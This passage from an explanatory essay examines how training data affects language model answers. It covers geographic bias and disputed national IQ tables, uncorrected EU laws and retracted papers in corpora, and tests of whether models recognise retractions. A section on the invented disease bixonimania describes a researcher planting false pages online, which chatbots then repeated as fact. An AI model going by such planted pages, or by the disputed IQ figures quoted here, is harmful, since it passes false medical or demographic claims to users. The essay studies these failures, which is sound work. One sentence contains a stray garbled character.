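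Models also rate poorer places lower on qualities that Lynn never tabulated. Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, gave models the coordinates, address and surroundings of 2,000 places around the world and asked for ratings from 0.0 to 9.9. Ratings for intelligence, attractiveness and morality all rose with infant survival, a stand-in for living standards, with correlations of up to 0.70. The models had no table of national attractiveness to copy, so the attractiveness ratings probably came from a general association between wealth and good qualities, which could also produce the intelligence ratings.

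More recent models show a similar pattern within a single country. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, to rate the people of China's 34 provinces and regions from 1 to 5 on eight traits. The highest and lowest regions differed by 1.5 to 2.5 points on intelligence, depending on the model. Regions with higher incomes and better internet access tended to score higher on competence, which included intelligence, and slightly lower on warmth. People hold similar mixed stereotypes. The models agreed closely on competence, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. The national IQ tables have no separate figures for mainland provinces, so this ranking must have come from another source.

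None of this shows that the tables have no influence on country rankings. It does show that a correlation with the tables proves very little on its own. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's estimates correlate at 0.75 with Lynn's figures and at 0.85 with school results. The correlation with Lynn that remains after allowing for school results is

$$\frac{0.75 - 0.85 \times 0.83}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.85^2)(1 - 0.83^2)}} \approx 0.15.$$

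An impressive match has become a weak one, and allowing for income as well could shrink it further.

Kerche and colleagues think that no single dataset explains the bias. They consider it intrinsic to such models because the training text reflects centuries in which rich countries did most of the writing, and they think better data or fairness metrics can only reduce the harm. They still recommend measures such as paying local archives for their material and requiring companies to report performance by place.

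Bias does seem to be "intrinsic", but the word is less helpful for describing how large the bias is. Manvi and colleagues found GPT-4 Turbo significantly less biased than Gemini Pro, so what developers do affects its size. Mild answers can be misleading, though. In the Chinese study, Claude Sonnet 5 varied its ratings least from region to region, but when it had to choose between two candidates who differed only in where they came from, its choices were among the most lopsided of the six models. Part of that contrast may come from the forced choice, which magnifies small leanings.

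### What to compare an estimate with

Researchers need reference values to show that a model's figures are biased. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), for example, compares models' estimates of climate opinion with measured values and finds larger errors for countries with lower incomes and less internet access. Researchers cannot check estimates of national IQ this way, because the measured values are themselves disputed.

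A good benchmark would not reveal where a model's answers come from. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small open models answer the European Social Survey as real respondents from 30 countries. In a separate experiment, Wang gave one of the models only each respondent's gender, age and year of birth, and its country averages were uncorrelated with the real ones (the median correlation was −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, and further details about the person did not consistently improve it. Wang notes that the name could call up either a country's measured attitudes or merely what people write about it, and that the model's answers don't show which. What people write could be wrong even where they agree, since Wang cites research in which human raters agreed with each other about national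 character but not with the measured traits of the populations.

In every condition, the models' estimates were also further from the real figures than a simple average of neighbouring countries' survey results. Lynn and Becker used much the same method to fill gaps in their table.

*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of bias: a model's picture of the world can differ from the real world or from an ideal one. If a model predicts that people from developing countries have less schooling, and official statistics agree, the prediction is biased only in the second sense, with equal treatment as the ideal.

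An estimate of 75 for sub-Saharan Africa is six points too high if Lynn and Meisenberg's figure of 69 is right, and about five points too low if Wicherts and colleagues' figure of 80 is right. The year also matters, since Scientific American reports that scores in Kenya rose by 26.3 points between 1984 and 1998. No estimate would be correct if, as Hope Not Hate's *What is race science?* (2024) argues, no existing test can compare intelligence across very different populations. It説 notes that even nonverbal tests require familiarity with things like paper and building blocks. In Asher's *'It's rigged'* (2026), Sear similarly calls intelligence difficult to define and measure.

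Manvi and colleagues chose the ideal world. Their bias score for sensitive topics is

$$B = \rho \times \text{MAD} \times a^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the model's ratings and a measure of living standards, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and $a$ is the share of questions the model answers. A model gets a perfect zero if it gives every place the same rating or refuses to answer. That makes sense for attractiveness. For IQ it would also reward a model that says every country averages 100, which is a false statement about test scores whatever one thinks the tests measure. Wicherts and colleagues themselves found averages well below 100 in Africa.

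Choi and colleagues tried a compromise for questions without a known answer. They asked models which permanent members of the UN Security Council are more "uncooperative", and compared the answers with a ranking based on the countries' votes. Relative to that ranking, the models' answers were harsher on China and Russia and more favourable to Britain, France and the United States. The votes are public facts, but using them as a baseline involves a judgement about what cooperation means, since a country may vote against a resolution because it is a bad one. School results would be the obvious equivalent for IQ, and they have the same weakness, because they partly measure schooling.

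Checking whether an answer describes its sources correctly seems more workable. For example, a reply might attribute the figure of 75.2 for Kenya to Lynn's dataset, describe the samples behind it and mention the competing estimates. A checker can test each of these claims against published documents without settling what the average intelligence of Kenyans is, or whether that phrase means anything.

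### Testing for the tables' fingerprint

No published study appears to have tested whether the tables have shaped the estimates stored in models' weights, although the methods to do so exist.

The test would have to run with search switched off, preferably on open models with public training corpora, so that researchers can confirm that the corpora contain the tables. It should include both the pretrained and finished versions of each model, because post-training can teach a model to decline a question whose answer it has stored. Researchers can test the pretrained version by having it complete the sentence "The average IQ in Sierra Leone is".

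Matching decimals are the best clue that a model has drawn on the tables. A model might infer a low number from school results and a vague impression of poverty, but it would not infer 45.07 from them. If it guessed evenly within a ten-point range, it would match a given two-decimal number about once in a thousand tries. Across 100 countries, the expected number of chance matches is 0.1, so even five exact matches would be hard to explain without the tables.

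Real models don't guess all numbers equally often, as they probably favour round ones. With an open model, researchers can account for this by comparing the probability of the table's figure with the probabilities of 99 invented figures that are close to it and have equally irregular decimals. If the model learned nothing from the table, the table's figure should be the most probable of the 100 for about one country in a hundred. Since the versions of the tables differ, the matches could also show which version the model had learned.

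Countries without any test data are also useful for checking whether a model learned its estimates from the table. In the earlier example, weighting the scores of Veltria's neighbours by length of border gave 84. A model that estimated Veltria's score only by assuming it resembles its neighbours would give something like 88, their plain average. An answer of exactly 84, along with similar matches for dozens of real countries, would suggest that the model learned the numbers from the table, because they don't correspond to anything in the world. Known mistakes could be used the same way. For example, a model that gives the mistaken 2006 figure for Equatorial Guinea very likely learned it from the tables or a copy.

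Researchers would also need to rule out that a model had guessed the figures well rather than memorised them. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that models ten times larger could reproduce an additional 19 percentage points of their training text. To check that the larger models weren't just better at predicting text, it compared them with models of similar size trained on other data, and concluded that the larger models had memorised more. The same comparison would work here with two models, only one of which had the tables in its corpus.

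*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) uses a different control to test whether models infer voters' ethnicity from their names or just remember voter files from the internet. It includes Alabama, which charges about $37,000 for its file, and South Carolina, which restricts access. Neither file has ever been posted online. If the models were only remembering, they should outperform an older statistical method only in states with freely available files, and the results do not fit that explanation. For IQ, researchers could recalculate the national averages from the same studies under different inclusion rules and keep the new table offline. A model that had learned Lynn's table should match it better than the unpublished one, especially in the decimals.

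Even after a positive result, the number could have come from a page that attacked Lynn, and the model might not use it when ranking countries, since Lehmann and colleagues found that direct comparisons often depart from the figures a model gives. To connect a stored figure to a ranking, researchers would have to retrain a model without the relevant pages, or estimate the pages' effect with influence functions. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a model could have learned the rough pattern in the tables without the exact figures, much as many people who have seen one of the coloured maps remember only that Africa was the darkest part.

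## Retracted papers and uncorrected laws in training data

Nobody can count the wrong national IQ figures in a training corpus, because no authority decides which figures are right. Laws, technical standards and scientific papers are easier to check because their publishers announce mistakes. The European Union issues corrigenda to its laws, the editors of the internet's technical standards (called RFCs) keep a list of errata, and journals retract papers. A corrigendum or an erratum is a separate document, so a developer who downloads only the originals gets the errors without the corrections.

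Gracia, the source of the earlier example about transport records, looked for such errors in four public training datasets in October 2026, then tested five models' answers about the corrected passages. Gracia preregistered the study by writing down the questions, methods and predictions before running each step, and timestamped the files in the Bitcoin blockchain. For three steps the timestamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so readers have to trust Gracia's own logs that the plans came first. Because of the preregistration, the record includes six failed control checks and several wrong predictions.

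### What the datasets contain

The legal dataset, EurlexResources, holds EU acts and is part of MultiLegalPile, a larger legal corpus. Gracia collected corrections that affect only the French, Italian or English version of an act, and searched the dataset's copy of each act for both the old and the new wording. The search distinguished the two in 2,082 cases, and the old wording was still there in 1,989 of them (95.5%).

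The 95.5% figure probably reflects how the dataset was built more than anyone's carelessness. The dataset contains acts as first published, and Gracia found no corrigenda among 337,204 documents. The figure depends on a search rule that changed midway. The rule failed its first check, with 24 of 30 cases right, so Gracia made it stricter and got 30 of 30 on a new sample. Even so, a much lower figure would be odd in a dataset without corrigenda.

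Many of the errors are harmless. In a random sample of 100 corrections, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Scope is the most debatable category, and excluding it leaves only 20. One of the more striking errors is in the uncorrected Italian version of a directive on company reporting, which covers firms with an average headcount "equal to 500" instead of "exceeding" 500. Read literally, it would apply to almost no company in Italy.

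Claude, Anthropic's model, made these classifications and did nearly all the other reading and judging in the study. Two readings agreed on what was serious in 95.8% of cases, but both came from Claude, so they could share mistakes. Gracia replaced a planned lawyer's review with one by ChatGPT and Gemini, which saw Claude's answers first. The only human reviewer was a law student who checked the published examples and six model answers. Gracia also co-founded Loxyn, which develops the measuring instrument used in the study and knowledge tools for businesses, so Loxyn stands to gain if people worry about uncorrected documents. These limits make it more important than usual that others can repeat the counts with the published data and scripts.

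The old wordings have also spread to ordinary websites. Gracia searched for 1,764 French and Italian errors in FineWeb-2, a large collection of web pages, and confirmed copies of 124. All but 11 of these were outside the EU's own sites. The count is a minimum, because an earlier attempt to estimate how widely the errors circulate failed its control twice.

Of 2,321 errors in internet standards, 60 appeared in a sample of about 1/150 of the English FineWeb. In one, a computer may begin a transmission with a "larger" window of data, when the correct word is "smaller". The count depends heavily on which date is used. It includes pages collected more than a month after someone reported the error. When Gracia instead used the date the erratum was last updated, only two cases were left, mostly because a 2019 migration had updated many entries at once.

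The largest count concerns science. Gracia took 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022 and looked for their titles and years in peS2o, the scientific part of an open pretraining corpus called Dolma. The search gave 12,651 matches. A first check of the matching failed (25 of 30), so Gracia kept the rule and measured its accuracy on 150 new cases, of which 145 were right:

$$12{,}651 \times \frac{145}{150} \approx 12{,}229.$$

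The corpus contains about a third of the retracted papers searched for, and nearly half of those in health and biology. For 79% of a sample of 145 papers, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction, which suggests that roughly 9,700 retracted papers appear there with no sign that they were retracted.

Besides plagiarism and duplicate publication, the notices cite errors or unreliable results in 27% of cases, a paper mill (a business that sells fake papers) or manipulated peer review in 22%, and manipulated or duplicated images in 17%. Only 7% mention falsified or fabricated data.

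### How the notice gets lost

Later papers that cite a retracted paper rarely mention the retraction, so a corpus may include them and still contain no record of it. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, collected 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cite a paper after its retraction. Only 722, about 5%, acknowledge the retraction. Authors cited the papers in much the same way before and after retraction.

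Citations to most retracted papers fade over time. Gracia found that 212 of 397 retracted papers had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction, but the median was one, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210 late citations. Gracia also used an AI reader to examine how authors use the retracted papers they cite, but this analysis failed its control, partly because publishers' sites blocked the reader. None of the 24 citations it could confirm mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results, but 24 cases are too few to give a good estimate of the usual rate.

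Retracted papers also persist on Wikipedia. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) classes 845 of 1,181 citations as problematic. Editors added 608 of these before the retraction and the other 237 afterwards, without a warning in the text.

Sometimes the paper itself has no retraction notice. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* checked 120 retracted papers and found that only 98 had a clear retraction label on at least one public version. Authors also leave copies on preprint servers and personal pages, where the publisher cannot mark them as retracted. A web crawler that finds one of these copies cannot identify the retraction from the text.

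Deleting every retracted paper from a training corpus can still leave in papers that repeat false results from retracted work. The biomedical dataset in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) covers about 10.5 million papers, of which about 219,000 cite at least one paper that journals had retracted by a chosen date. Journals later retracted only 683 of these. Many of the rest probably mention the retracted paper only in passing and are fine, but any that repeat a false result have no retraction notice.

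### What five models answered

Gracia turned the serious legal corrections into 59 questions whose answers differ between the erroneous and corrected versions. Five models answered them without any documents: three from the French company Mistral, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. Of the 295 answers, 57 matched the erroneous version, 70 matched the corrected version, and 168 matched neither. Only one of those 168 was a "don't know" response.

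The study's main result is that models gave the old version in 57 of the 127 answers that committed to a version, or 45%. Because the 59 questions differ so much, the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 60%. Among these answers, the rate was 53% for those about scope and 32% for the rest. The larger models did no better than the smallest.

The 45% figure is hard to interpret. A model that had read neither version and picked one at random would be wrong half the time. Gracia also asked no questions about passages that never needed correcting, so the test can't show that models do worse on corrected laws than on other obscure points of EU law.

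The five models agreed with each other far more often than they would have by guessing at random. All five gave the old version on three questions and the corrected version on six. One of the three concerned plastics that touch food, and every model answered that a certain test was optional, although the corrected law makes it mandatory. If each model had answered independently at the average rates, the expected number of questions with five matching errors would be about 0.02 out of 59. Perhaps the old text was in every model's training data. Or the question may have made one answer sound more natural, leading models trained in similar ways to make the same guess.

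### Both versions side by side

Gracia next showed the same models the old and new passages together, marked A and B, and asked which one was correct and in force. One set of prompts contained only the two passages. A second also named the act and the passage's location in it, and a third labelled one passage "original text" and the other "corrigendum", each with its date. Every pair appeared in both orders, which makes $59 \times 5 \times 3 \times 2 = 1{,}770$ answers.

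Without labels, the models chose the corrected version in 53% of cases. This mostly reflects a bias toward one answer letter rather than knowledge of the law. The four larger models answered "B" in 82% to 95% of cases, and always answering "B" scores exactly 50% when each pair is shown in both orders. These models picked the same version in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs. Naming the act made no difference.

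With labels, the four larger models chose the corrected version in 99% to 100% of cases and were consistent across the two orders for 235 of the 236 pairs. Mistral 7B, the smallest model, chose the corrected version in 65% of cases.

So the larger models could apply the rule that an official correction replaces the original, but they had no record of which text was the original and which was the correction. The phrase "at least one year" contains no sign that it is out of date, and "at least two years" looks just as much like law. Most of the missing records do exist. The EU's legal website links acts to their corrigenda, and OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, marks 392 of the 397 retracted papers in Gracia's citation sample as retracted.

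Gracia acknowledges that the labelled test was easy, because the prompt included a statement that one passage came from a corrigendum and the label showed which one. The test also supplied the date and status together, so it can't show whether a date alone would be enough. Because the label was in the prompt, the result is relevant to retrieval, where a system could add the status of each document it finds. It doesn't show what the same label would do in a training corpus, where the model would have to store the link between a passage and its status and use it months later to answer a question that mentions neither. Other experiments address that by adding source labels during training.

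Even in retrieval, real searches rarely return exactly one copy of each version. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables with conflicting facts about invented people, buildings and events, and varied the source named for each table. The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. A search for an EU rule might well return several websites with the old wording and a single corrigendum. Schuster and colleagues did not test a label as explicit as "corrigendum", and Gracia did not test repetition, so it is unclear whether the label would outweigh repetition of the old wording.

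### Why the answers can't be traced to the datasets

Gracia found errors in both the datasets and the models' answers, but doesn't claim that the first caused the second. Mistral, Meta and Alibaba have not published their training corpora, so outsiders cannot check whether EurlexResources was in them. If the models did learn the old wordings, the source could have been the EU's own journal or any of the websites that copied them.

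In the only direct test, the comparison described earlier, the model trained on the legal corpus preferred the errors no more than the general model it came from did. Under a second scoring method, it preferred them 4.1 percentage points less often. When Gracia kept only the 1,334 cleanest pairs, both models slightly favored the corrected wording.

This doesn't show that the datasets are harmless either. The legal model is an older type that fills in blanks in sentences rather than writing answers, and the general model may have already been trained on many of the same laws from the web. If so, the extra legal training would have changed little. A better test would train two otherwise identical models, one on the acts as published and the other on the corrected texts, and ask both the 59 questions.

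### Asking a model whether a paper still stands

A more direct question for retracted papers is whether the model has information about the retraction. In 2025 Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, and several colleagues had ChatGPT assess 217 papers that journals had retracted or critics had flagged, 30 times each. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, none of the 6,510 reports mentioned the problems. That left open whether the model lacked information about them or had it but didn't include it in the reports.

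In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three open models, without web access, on 161 retracted papers that had attracted unusual attention on social media. All the papers had been retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The study gave the models each paper's title and abstract and asked whether it had been retracted. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered no for 82% of the papers, Google's Gemma 3 27B for 84% and DeepSeek R1 for 88%. The models would probably miss a larger share of ordinary retractions, which attract less attention.

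The models had learned something about the retractions in training. All three identified the same 14 papers as retracted, whereas independent guessing at the same rates would produce an overlap of about 0.5 papers. But the details they gave were mostly wrong. Asked about a withdrawn paper on superconductivity, Gemma gave data fabrication as a reason, but the journal's notice cites the paper's account of its materials, measurements and data processing. When a model answered no, it often explained that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction. It had apparently judged only from that text, so a differently worded prompt might have elicited more of what it had learned.

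False alarms were rare. Thelwall ran the same check on 34,070 sound papers from eight journals and, using titles and abstracts, got 28 false claims of retraction and about 48,800 correct answers. Using full texts, he got 55 false claims. Nearly half of the full-text replies were missing or in the wrong format, so the real rate is less certain than it looks.

Rare false alarms can still outnumber the true ones, because retracted papers are rarer still. Suppose that 2,000 of a million papers are retracted, and that a model recognises 15% of those and wrongly flags 0.06% of the rest, which is about what Thelwall found for abstracts. The share of its flags that are right is then

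$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 0.15}{2{,}000 \times 0.15 + 998{,}000 \times 0.0006} \approx 0.33.$$

Two out of three papers that it flagged would be sound, and it would have missed 1,700 bad ones.

Other tests found far more false alarms. Retraction Watch reports that Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else, 50 were sound papers of his, and 32 were by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers and about 4.5% of his namesakes' papers. Thelwall's prompts left out authors' names, which may explain much of the difference. The models seem to have learned to associate Boldt's name with retractions without learning which papers were retracted, so they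 sometimes flagged his sound papers and, less often, papers by others with the same name.

Thelwall's set of sound papers accidentally included three retracted ones. Each had "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title, and models given the full text identified them as retracted in eight of nine cases. As in Gracia's test, the models did well when the document included its status.

### With search switched on

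Thelwall's models could not look anything up, but a product with search can, in principle, find the retraction notice. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools in the summer of 2025 on 15 retracted papers, including the ten most cited retracted papers. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the paper was retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the 15 papers. Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, three tools made for researchers, did not do so for any.

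The scoring was strict. A tool that answers each question correctly 88% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right about 53% of the time, which matches ChatGPT 5's score. Vague warnings such as "controversial" also counted as wrong. But the scoring rules don't explain why SciSpace included the retracted paper in its overviews without a warning in eight of 15 cases, while Microsoft's Copilot did so in two.

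Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that the research tools rely on databases that are seldom updated. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes seeing something similar in his own trials. The research tool Undermind often detected a retraction if its record of the paper had "RETRACTED" in the title, but missed it otherwise. The deep research modes of OpenAI and Gemini, which search the open web at length, did well.

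The best evidence that better records help research tools avoid retracted papers comes from Consensus. For MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), journalists asked research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. In June 2025, Consensus used 18 of them without mentioning the retractions, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, and in August it cited only five. That is a large drop, though the company may have changed other things in those two months.

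A model that rarely cites retracted papers can still give unreliable answers. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked three models which study had reached a given conclusion about stem cells. The correct answer was always a retracted paper. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its 93 answers on retracted papers and pointed out the retraction in nearly two-thirds of those. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, but it invented references in 82 answers. The best answer to such a question names the paper and says that the journal retracted it, but a tool cannot do this if it deletes all retracted papers from its index.

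Compiling more complete retraction data would also take a lot of work. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, told MIT Technology Review that an accurate database has to be compiled by hand, and that nobody has the resources to make it comprehensive. Publishers mark withdrawn papers in different ways, and a label such as "correction" or "expression of concern" can stand for anything from a conflict of interest to bad data.

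All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. For the leading models of late 2026 with search on, there appear to be only anecdotes and no systematic tests. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on whether soy labels affect taste. It recommended a study by Brian Wansink, a food researcher known for his many retractions, and described it as peer-reviewed, although the journal had retracted it in 2017. For a question about the immune system, ChatGPT offered a 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation", although the journal had withdrawn it for falsified data in July 2024. McIntosh and Agrawal don't report whether ChatGPT searched the web or how many other questions they tried, so these two cases can't be used to estimate an error rate. But both retraction notices were more than two years old, so a lookup in an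 up-to-date retraction database should have caught them.

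## An invented disease, a nonsense phrase and planted news

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, made up an eye disease called bixonimania. She wanted to show her students where language models get their information, so she planted a few false pages about the disease on the web and then asked chatbots about it. A system can look up whether a journal has retracted a paper, but the pages about bixonimania carried no official warning for almost two years. Because she invented the disease, no page about it is older than hers, so the false information is unusually easy to trace.

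### Four pages about a disease

According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an April 2026 report in *Nature*, her team published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post studies before peer review. The first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024. The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 26 April, and the second, *Bixonimania* (2024), on 6 May. The papers describe a pink discolouration of the eyelids and attribute it to blue light.

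A doctor who read either paper would have noticed something was wrong. Osmanovic Thunström chose the disease's name because "mania" is a term from psychiatry. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". The "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which run from green to red. The second paper describes recruiting "fifty made-up individuals" and reports results for skin types Q and Z, on a scale that goes from I to VI. Both papers acknowledge funding from a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*. The results section of the first paper includes the remark that "this entire paper is made up" just after the accuracy figure.

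Most of these signs are deep in the text. The first paper's abstract has no joke funders and no admission, and apart from the wavelengths it reads like an ordinary study of image recognition. A search tool that passes a model only the abstract or a short extract would have left out the admission, though nobody seems to have checked whether this happened. The formal style may also have made models more likely to repeat the false claims. ThePrint's *Researchers published fake studies on a made-up disease. AI fell for it* (2026) cites a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which found that models produce more false information when the source looks like a professional medical text than when it looks like social media.

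ThePrint dates the first chatbot answers about bixonimania to mid-April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini said it was caused by excessive exposure to blue light and recommended seeing an ophthalmologist, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the condition.

Copilot's sentence could be made up, since a model can write something that vague about any disease-like word. Gemini's answer is better evidence, because nothing in the name "bixonimania" suggests blue light. If the date is right, Gemini also gave this answer before either paper was online. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, like many retellings, attributes the answers to the two papers, but the earliest answers can only have come from the blog posts.

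Osmanovic Thunström instead says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the information entered through Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that many developers use for training. This is hard to believe for the answers of spring 2024, because training takes so long that a blog post from March could hardly have been in the weights of a product on sale in April. Live web access, which she mentions later in the interview, explains the speed much better.

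The chatbots' answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. When she described only her symptoms, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. Someone who asked about the disease by name got it at once, because no other pages contained the name. The published accounts quote single answers without saying how many questions the team asked, so they can't show how often an ordinary user with sore eyes would have heard of bixonimania.

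### One in 90,000

Both ThePrint and NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition* report that Perplexity also gave the disease's prevalence as one person in 90,000. The figure appears to come from the first paper, whose abstract puts the prevalence at "roughly 1 in 90,000 individuals". The second paper calls the disease very rare and gives no figure.

A coincidence is possible but unlikely. If a model made up a prevalence of one in $N$, where $N$ is a single digit followed by three, four or five zeros, it would have 27 numbers to choose from. It would pick 90,000 about 4% of the time if it chose evenly, and probably less often in practice, because 10,000 and 100,000 are more natural guesses. This match is weaker evidence than a match on an odd decimal such as Sierra Leone's 45.07, but Perplexity works by looking up pages, and very few pages about bixonimania existed.

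So the figure almost certainly came from the planted text, though not necessarily from the paper. The news reports don't give the date of Perplexity's answer. If it was before 26 April, the most likely source is the first blog post, titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?" The paper's reference list links to a Medium account called "gptmanuscript". The name suggests that a language model may have helped write the hoax, in which case the 90,000 figure might originally have come from that model.

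### Into a journal and out again

In November 2024, the disease appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports on 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in northern India. In a paragraph on screen time, it calls bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". POM stands for periorbital melanosis, the medical term for dark circles. The article cites the second fake paper, whose full title includes the phrase "an RCT with an r-BS design".

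NDTV takes the citation as a sign that researchers rely on AI-generated references. That may be true here, but the team could equally have found the paper through an ordinary search and cited it without reading it. *Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026, after *Nature* had asked about it. The stated reason was three irrelevant references, one of them to "a fictitious disease", so the retraction alone is little evidence against the measurements on the 250 patients.

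By then the chatbots' answers had become inconsistent. In March 2026, ChatGPT described bixonimania to *Nature* as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but when the magazine asked again a few days later, ChatGPT described the disease as real. ThePrint quotes another answer, without naming the model, that describes it as a "proposed subtype of periorbital melanosis".

That last phrase may come from the journal article by Banchhor and colleagues, which uses "periorbital melanosis" throughout and presents bixonimania as a form of it. Both fake papers write "hyperpigmentation" and never use "melanosis". A model could have swapped one synonym for the other without drawing on the article, but the wording fits Osmanovic Thunström's suspicion that the article made AI systems more likely to present the disease as real. She has not measured that effect.

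Google told *Nature* that the early answers came from an older model, and OpenAI said that its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information. A better model could help, for example by flagging a disease with four pages and a cartoon sponsor as suspicious, but it would still have found the same pages. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* only on 10 April 2026, three days after *Nature* published its report, and gave "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason. NDTV reports that the chatbots' answers began to change once the experiment was public.

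### A phrase from two columns

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that has appeared in about two dozen scientific papers. Electron microscopes come in several kinds, including scanning and transmission, but none is vegetative. Because nobody would write the phrase on purpose, it can be used to trace text that people or machines have copied without understanding.

Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* describes how the phrase came to light. In November 2022, a Russian chemist who writes under a pseudonym noticed it in a paper on waste water and commented on PubPeer, a site where researchers discuss published work. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for fraudulent papers in his spare time, then searched for other papers containing it and found that most of them had authors from Iran.

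Magazinov also speculated that the phrase originated in a 1959 biology article printed in two columns, where "vegetative" ends a line in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that reads straight across the page joins them. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) found the same kind of faulty scan in two articles from the 1950s. They added a second possible source, the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning", which differ by a single dot. Two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, used the phrase in English captions and abstracts.

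The Farsi explanation seems better for the papers themselves. It accounts for the authors' nationality and gives a phrase that makes sense in context. The publisher MDPI corrected the wording in one of the affected articles to "scanning electron microscopy". A scanning error in a 1950s American journal would explain neither fact, though it could well explain how the phrase got into a language model.

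Publishers' reactions varied. Springer Nature retracted the paper on waste water in 2024 for problems that included a compromised peer review. Elsevier at first defended the use of the phrase in a paper about bacterial cellulose made from date syrup. The journal's editor-in-chief said the words were short for electron microscopy of "vegetative structures", but bacteria have no such structures in any relevant sense. Elsevier later issued a correction.

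### How strong is the case against Common Crawl?

To test whether language models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave several models the beginning of passages from the original papers and looked at how each model continued. BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 (2020) produced it consistently, and the researchers found it again in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They concluded from public information about the models' training data that Common Crawl was the most likely source.

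The write-up is unclear about which model the test used. The text names GPT-3, but the screenshot of the result shows a version of GPT-3.5 released three years later, where the 17 most likely continuations all contain the phrase. If the test used only the later model, the phrase could have entered the training data at any time up to that release, including the years when the Iranian papers were growing in number.

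The result does establish that the phrase is in the weights of at least one model. The screenshot shows a program that continues a text without searching the web, and a model that had learned only good English would be more likely to produce "scanning" or "transmission". The evidence for bixonimania is much weaker, because nobody reports having switched search off.

The evidence that the phrase came from Common Crawl is weaker. GPT-3's training data included a filtered version of the archive, and the data for GPT-2 and BERT did not, which fits that explanation. But the three models also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate Common Crawl as the cause. GPT-3 was also trained on two large collections of books that GPT-2 was not trained on, and it has 175 billion weights, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. The memorisation experiments described earlier found that larger models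 memorise more of the same text, so a smaller model might have been trained on the phrase without retaining it. BERT differs even more, because it fills gaps in sentences instead of continuing them.

Common Crawl is still the best guess because it is by far the largest collection and contains many scanned papers and journal pages. Searching its pre-2020 archives for the phrase would be a more direct test. Snoswell and colleagues report no such search. The archives are public, but they run to millions of gigabytes, and the team points out that few researchers outside large companies can work at that scale. Even finding the phrase there would only show that GPT-3 could have learned it from Common Crawl, and formal attribution methods would be needed to establish that it did.

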